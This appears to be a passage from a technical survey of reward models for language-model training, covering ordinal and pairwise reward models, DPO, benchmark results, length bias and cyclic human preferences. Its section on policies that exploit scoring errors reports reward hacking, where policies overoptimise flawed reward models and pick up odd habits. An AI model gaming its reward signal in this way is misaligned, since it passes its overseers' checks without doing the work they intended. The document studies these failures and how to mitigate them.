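### Distributions over grades

A single reward can't show whether a response is certainly mediocre or possibly excellent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each grade on a fixed scale. The probability of the recorded choice is then the probability that the preferred response gets the higher grade:

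$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s)\sum_{t<s} p_r(t).$$

Suppose there are three grades, and that from lowest to highest the preferred response has probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. By the formula, the preferred response gets the higher grade with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52. The rejected response gets the higher grade with probability 0.18, and they tie with probability 0.30. Training on the first probability moves the preferred response towards the top grades and the rejected one towards the bottom. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 69.9 for a 27-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that writes a critique before giving a grade. The two also differ in their starting models and data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution.

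*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to turn random noise into a reward in ten steps, guided by a language model's hidden state, without fixing the grades in advance. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible rewards. The network needs rewards to train on, which comparisons don't supply, so for data with only comparisons the researchers made up targets one point apart, centred on zero, and added the usual logistic loss.

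A wide spread in the samples indicates a less reliable prediction. Skipping the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain predictions raised the model's accuracy on a test of helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to choose for every pair, penalising responses with widely spread rewards raised accuracy by less than 0.4 points. The samples formed separate clusters in 63% of cases where human raters were sharply divided, but also in 38% of cases where the raters nearly agreed.

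### Comparing two responses directly

Some models take both responses as input and predict which is better, without scoring either. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models can represent cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. However, they need more computation to rank many responses. A scoring model needs 16 scores to rank 16 responses, while comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. The answer may also depend on which response comes first, and checking both orders raises the total to 240.

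In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge pairs of stories. Some models answered "A" or "B" immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, and training raised the accuracy of one with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%.

A judge that works from written criteria may need much less data. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model writes criteria for each comparison and a judge applies them. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after about 3,000 training examples, though the researchers tried up to 20,000.

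### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the same comparisons without a separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, it starts from the policy π that maximises reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before this stage. For that policy, the reward of a response y to a prompt x must equal $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\big)$, which contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. If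 β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 53.5%. The ratio of probabilities can also serve as a reward, and *RewardBench* (2024) tested DPO models as reward models in this way. Ordinary DPO learns only from responses already in the data, while online DPO repeatedly generates new pairs from the current policy and has a judge choose between them.

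### Scores on current benchmarks

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the one good response a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "ties" prompts have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and test whether the model scores all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one. These are some of the best published scores, all from 2025:

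| Model | Average | Safety | Staying on topic | Facts | Ties | Maths | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version | 86.5 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit 72B | 82.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
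| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The last three are language models acting as judges, and newer judges may score higher. The 40M version was also trained on comparisons that the filters had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The two diffusion reward models from September 2026 scored about 66, but they were trained on far less data and left the underlying language model unchanged.

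The benchmark mostly tests whether a model recognises correct and appropriate responses. A test made from people's choices between chatbots is a better guide to their taste. On this test, the 40M version agreed with 79.8% of the choices, compared with 64.2% for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

A good benchmark score does predict success at one common task, choosing the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick one of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

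### Scores that follow length and style

Long responses are often better, so a network can predict many choices from length alone. Early in training, a WorldPM model predicted the choice correctly in 82% of the pairs where people preferred the longer response, but in only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. More training improved accuracy on the pairs where the shorter response was preferred, without reducing it on the others.

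RM-Bench measures how far style can mislead a reward model. In its easy pairs the better response is also the more elaborate one, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the worse response is more elaborate. Liu and colleagues give these results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B (older) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 70B (older) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
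| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The older 27-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. Better data and larger networks both reduced the problem, with no change to the loss function. Some variants of DPO adjust for length directly. Raheja and Pochhi describe one, SimPO, which divides the log-probability of each response by its length so that the result doesn't depend on the number of words.

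### Weak transfer to new prompts

High scores on a familiar test may not carry over to other prompts. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the new test offers four responses instead of two. But Liu and colleagues also found that as open models improved from about 80 to over 90 on the original test, their results on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

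Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores carry over to training by using 17 reward models to train the same policy. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that they matched the policy in model lineage and training prompts. Results fell sharply if the reward model started from a different branch of the same model family, or if its training prompts differed from the policy's. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy. The researchers recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own language model and prompts.

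Reward models can sometimes transfer to different subject matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models on 800,000 comparisons from each of several forums and tested them on people's choices between chatbots. Training on votes from all of StackExchange gave 62.8% accuracy, and training on votes from its mathematics board alone gave 62.9%, while training on Reddit votes gave only 55.1%.

### Policies that exploit scoring errors

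Training a policy against a reward model selects for responses that the model overrates. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that, as a policy moves away from its starting point, true quality first rises and then levels off or falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. To measure this, researchers usually use a large reward model's scores as the true quality, in place of human judgments.

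Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

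$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. No method can do better than pick the best of those 2pM responses, because the data contain no information about the rest, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If one response in a thousand is relevant, a million comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a hundred million at most 4.9σ. Once K exceeds that logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, but it gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

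A neural network is useful because it can generalise from one response to similar ones. The theory assumes independent rewards, which rule this out, so it needs experimental support. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The best true reward closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain from this 500-fold increase in data would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, however, log M fitted almost as well, and on that curve 150 million would be enough.

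Raychev and colleagues found that using a more accurate judge often resulted in a worse policy. They used their judges to train story-writing policies by online DPO, then rated the policies with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with a direct judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained with a more accurate reasoning judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating (a rescaled Bradley–Terry score) rose to 803 and then fell to 501. When they instead used the version of that judge that had not yet been trained on comparisons, the policy ended at 542.

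Even the highly rated policies had learned odd habits. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak for the direct judge began with the same line. The 32-billion-parameter judge was itself a direct judge, so it may share the other direct judges' preferences. A different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from the direct-judge policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a difference. No people rated the stories.

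The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, but a strong penalty also prevents real improvement. In the story experiments, lowering the penalty's weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. Larger judges helped too, even when they were bigger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best direct judge was the largest, with 14 billion. Stopping the judge's training early also helped in one test, where a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

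Another approach is to distrust high rewards when the evidence for them is weak. Ensemble methods train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an error in one has less effect, while pessimistic methods lower the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which these methods reduced exploitation, including those in a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues. According to the paper's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

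## Models that can represent cycles and disagreement

A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent a cycle, but some newer models can. How useful they are depends on whether the cycles in comparison data come from random error, from one person judging different pairs by different attributes, or from pooling the judgments of people who disagree.

### Three causes of a cycle

Counting cycles is a poor way to find out whether preferences are cyclic, because random error easily produces cycles among options that are about equally good. Someone who compares three options by tossing a coin for each pair gives cyclic answers a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. If the options are equal, asking each question 101 times and taking the majority doesn't help, because each majority is still equally likely to go either way.

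A single person's preferences can also form a real cycle if, as Raheja and Pochhi put it, different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose three flats cost 900, 950 and 1,000 euros a month, and the more expensive ones are larger. A tenant who ignores a difference of 50 euros prefers the 950-euro flat to the 900-euro one, and the 1,000-euro flat to the 950-euro one. But a difference of 100 euros matters to her, so she prefers the 900-euro flat to the 1,000-euro one.

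Condorcet showed how pooling creates a cycle with only three voters:

| Voter | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Each column has two votes out of three, so the majorities form a cycle although no voter has one.

The percentages in the table also provide a test of whether pooling explains a cycle. Anyone with a ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements, so in a group of such people the three percentages can add up to at most 200. Random errors don't raise this limit if each person's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Condorcet's voters reach the limit, and so does the three-option dataset from earlier sections (70 + 70 + 60). The percentages for the tenant's cycle add up to 300. A total clearly above 200 means that pooling isn't the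 whole explanation, but a lower total doesn't prove that it is.

### When a reward can reproduce the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward function give y a higher reward than y′ whenever more than half of people prefer y, regardless of the size of the majority. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

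If majority preferences contain a cycle, no reward function can reproduce them, because each option in the cycle would need a higher reward than the next, and the first would need a higher reward than itself. If there are no cycles, a reward function exists. We can always arrange the options in a line so that each beats the next by adding them one at a time, placing each new option just before the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Without cycles, each option also beats everything further down the line, because a later option that beat an earlier one would complete a cycle. Rewards that decrease along the line therefore reproduce every majority preference.

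Liu, Long and colleagues also estimate how often cycles arise. They simulated a large population ranking three options, with every division of people among the six possible rankings equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. If instead three people each pick a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. This chance rises with the number of options. Thirty options can be divided into ten separate triples, so the chance that at least one of these is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 43%. With 300 options it is over 99%.

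These figures assume that everyone has a strict ranking and that all rankings are equally likely. The paper extends the result to people with somewhat similar tastes. Each person builds a ranking by drawing options one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches one as the number of options grows.

This extension describes a small panel judging many responses better than it describes a whole population, because the theorem keeps the number of people fixed while adding options. In that model, the chance that a person ranks one option above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so in a large enough crowd the majority prefers the option with the higher weight in every pair, and there is no cycle. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three people produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a crowd of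 thousands practically never does.

### Vectors in place of scores

The general preference model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each option a vector. In the simplest version, option a has two coordinates, $(x_a, y_a)$, and the log-odds that people prefer a to b are the cross product

$$x_a y_b - y_a x_b.$$

Swapping a and b reverses the sign, which makes the two probabilities add up to one. Mathematicians call such a product skew-symmetric. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.847) and C = (−1, −0.405) fit the three-option dataset exactly:

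| Comparison | Cross product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.847 − 0 × 0 = 0.847 | 70% |
| B over C | 0 × (−0.405) − 0.847 × (−1) = 0.847 | 70% |
| C over A | (−1) × 0 − (−0.405) × 1 = 0.405 | 60% |

An option beats every option whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Vectors spread around a full circle can therefore form a cycle. If all the second coordinates are 1, the cross product becomes $x_a - x_b$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model with the first coordinates as scores.

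With longer vectors, the model adds up the cross products from several planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the number of options is even, vectors with as many coordinates as there are options can reproduce any set of log-odds. Because such a model can fit random error just as well, an exact fit is no evidence that a cycle is real.

In the neural version, a language model produces a vector for each response instead of a single reward. Like a scoring model, it needs only one pass per response, and the cross products add little computation. The network also computes a weight for each plane from the prompt.

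To test the general preference model, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted all the test comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can get more than two thirds of the comparisons in a three-way cycle right. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them, because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves.

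On the original RewardBench, the best version of the general preference model scored 82.3 and a Bradley–Terry model scored 74.9 when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. When the researchers used the models to train a policy, the general preference model led to more wins against GPT-4 Turbo but also to longer responses. After the third and final round of training, the Bradley–Terry model had the higher length-adjusted win rate in all four settings.

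A cyclic model also needs a different way to choose a response, because there may be no best one. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. If one option beats all the others, the policy always chooses it, even if the others form a cycle. Otherwise it chooses at random. For the three-option dataset, the policy picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and wins half its comparisons against each option.

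### Splitting the data into scores and a cycle

The general preference model doesn't say how much of a dataset is cyclic. The Hodge decomposition does. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, borrowed it from geometry, where it splits a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. Let $\ell_{ab}$ be the observed log-odds of a over b, and $m_{ab}$ the number of comparisons between them. The method chooses the scores that minimise

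$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} m_{ab}\,\big[\ell_{ab}-(s_a-s_b)\big]^2,$$

and whatever the score differences leave unexplained is the cyclic part.

When people compare every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options. In the three-option dataset, A scores (0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147, B scores 0 and C scores −0.147:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
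|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

The scores are close to the Bradley–Terry scores of 0.134, 0 and −0.134, but the cyclic part accounts for 92% of the sum of squared log-odds. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a certificate of the ranking's reliability, and by that measure the ranking here explains very little. But with only ten comparisons per pair, the cyclic part's estimate of 0.700 has a standard error of about 0.39, so random error could have produced it. Unlike the number of cycles, the cyclic part shrinks towards its true size as data accumulate.

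The calculation only requires solving a system of linear equations, so it avoids the NP-hard search for a minimum-violation ranking. It minimises squared errors rather than violations, so its ranking can differ from the minimum-violation one. Log-odds are infinite when everyone agrees on a pair, so such data need an adjustment or another measure of preference, such as the average difference in ratings.

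With incomplete data, the cyclic part splits into local cycles, among three options that people compared with each other, and global cycles, which run through longer loops. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their inconsistencies are local, so the ranking can be trusted for foods that are far apart in it.

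Data can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives an example in which three options have equally spaced scores and the cyclic part has a fixed size. The preferences are transitive if the gap between neighbouring scores is more than half the cyclic part, and strongly transitive if the gap is more than twice the cyclic part. In the three-option dataset the preferences form a cycle, because the gap is 0.147 and would have to exceed 0.350 for them to be transitive.

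With fifty options, the cyclic part has 1,176 free values, so Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-way cycles that explains it. Several sets sometimes tie for smallest, though Singh and Davidov expect this to be rare in practice.

### Reward models with a separate cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, applied the same idea to neural reward models in May 2026. Their hybrid model adds a score difference to a cross product:

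$$\log\text{-odds}(a \succ b) = r_a - r_b + (x_a y_b - y_a x_b).$$

The hybrid model includes a separate reward score because cross products represent a clear winner badly. Suppose one option beats three others that form a cycle. In a single plane, the three losers must all lie within half a turn of the winner, in the same direction. But options within half a turn can't form a cycle, since each beats all those further round. More planes solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle leaves no position for an option that beats all its members. In the hybrid model, an option with a high enough reward can always beat them all.

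They trained all the models on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, 2 coordinates | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, 4 coordinates | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a reward | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates and a reward | 57.1 | 70.7 |

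The general preference model's advantage on the original benchmark almost disappears on RewardBench 2. The hybrid model is slightly ahead, but removing its rule that all vectors have length one raised the score of the larger four-coordinate version to 71.3, so differences of this size may mean nothing. RewardBench 2 also mostly tests whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones, which doesn't require representing cycles.

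The model also does not separate the two parts cleanly. The vectors should average zero, because a non-zero average acts like an additional score, but in one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51).

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the general preference model without a separate score and treats its planes as different aspects of quality. The method rescales each plane during training so that the policy can't gain by improving on only one. The resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 41.9% for a policy trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. With a single plane, which is enough to represent a cycle, the win rate was only 44.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from measuring several aspects of quality rather than from representing cycles.

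### Mixtures of people with different rankings

If cycles come from pooling, a more natural model gives each group of people its own scores. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, group k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma(s_{k,a}-s_{k,b}),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Three groups can reproduce Condorcet's cycle as closely as one likes, if the scores within each group are far enough apart.

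The groups are hard to recover from the data. Suppose that half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B, or if everyone chose by tossing a coin. No number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish these populations. Asking people to rank all three options would, because B is always in the middle in the first population and A in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise answers alone can't, in general, identify the hidden types of annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

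Stronger assumptions make the problem solvable. With two groups and n options, a Bradley–Terry mixture has 2n − 1 unknowns, and the data supply n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Four options give 7 unknowns and only 6 probabilities, but five give 9 unknowns and 10 probabilities. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that such two-group mixtures are generically identifiable, meaning that exact probabilities determine the groups except in a set of special cases with zero volume. Two equal groups with opposite scores are one such case. Fang and colleagues contrast this with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions besides swapping the names of the groups. The distinction matters in practice because identifying the groups may take an enormous amount of data when a population is close to an exception.

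Different questions can help more than a better model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares anonymous forced choices with two richer kinds of data, repeated answers from the same person and the option to abstain. Three populations that look identical in forced choices then come apart:

| Reason for a 50–50 split | Same answer when asked again | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with firm, opposite preferences | always | none |
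| Everyone's preference changes at random | half the time | none |
| Nobody can rank the options | half the time, if forced to choose | everyone |

The paper warns that a lasting disagreement may not reflect a difference in values, and that a person who abstains may be indifferent rather than unable to compare.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Language models also make cyclic choices, and they can be asked the same question many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which has also collected human answers.

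The researchers first tested whether one noisy ordering could explain the choices. They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that random error would cause if each item had a single score. The simulation did not assume a particular formula for the probabilities. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and they remained significant within a single prompt wording and order of presentation. Some of them were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

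They then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rate of random answers. They tested the mixtures by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the missing choices. The mixtures did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

The human answers to the Moral Machine split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, is a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, is a preference for protecting doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, has no clear interpretation. A single ranking would have hidden the second component. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the same task had only one component, which resembled the largest human one.

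Components don't always represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two components and 41st in its main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the question has a correct answer.

The mixtures also leave some of the intransitivity unexplained. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had essentially one component, even though the researchers report significant violations for every model and task. Other fits used almost all five components, and in tests on artificial data the method was less reliable with five components. Chawla and colleagues say they can't rule out errors that are correlated across comparisons, and they didn't test whether the models weigh different attributes in different pairs.

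### Are most cycles noise or pooling?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Skywork reward models, treat cycles mainly as a data problem. They accept that human preferences are often intransitive, but report that cycles typically appear as clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses. Their pipeline corrects or down-weights such labels when they contradict a reward model trained on checked data. That reward model is transitive, so its scores would contradict a real cycle too. The good results of their filtering show that removing these labels does little harm on current benchmarks, but do not show that the labels were mistakes.

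Jiang and colleagues argue instead that cycles may be inherent in the data. They point out that Condorcet's table also works for one person if its rows are three criteria instead of three voters. Someone who picks whichever option wins on two of the three criteria will choose in a cycle every time. Psychologists have looked for such people since Amos Tversky's experiments in 1969. Singh and Davidov list several studies that found intransitive choices and others that dispute how common such choices are.

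Pooling and error are the better default explanations for a cycle in data from many people, because both are certain to occur, while researchers still dispute how common cycles within one person are. Benchmark results are consistent with this, since the ability to represent cycles has improved models' scores very little. But those benchmarks contain few questions of taste, where cycles are most likely. A direct test would be to have the same people compare all three pairs of options several times, and check whether any one person's percentages for choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to clearly more than 200.
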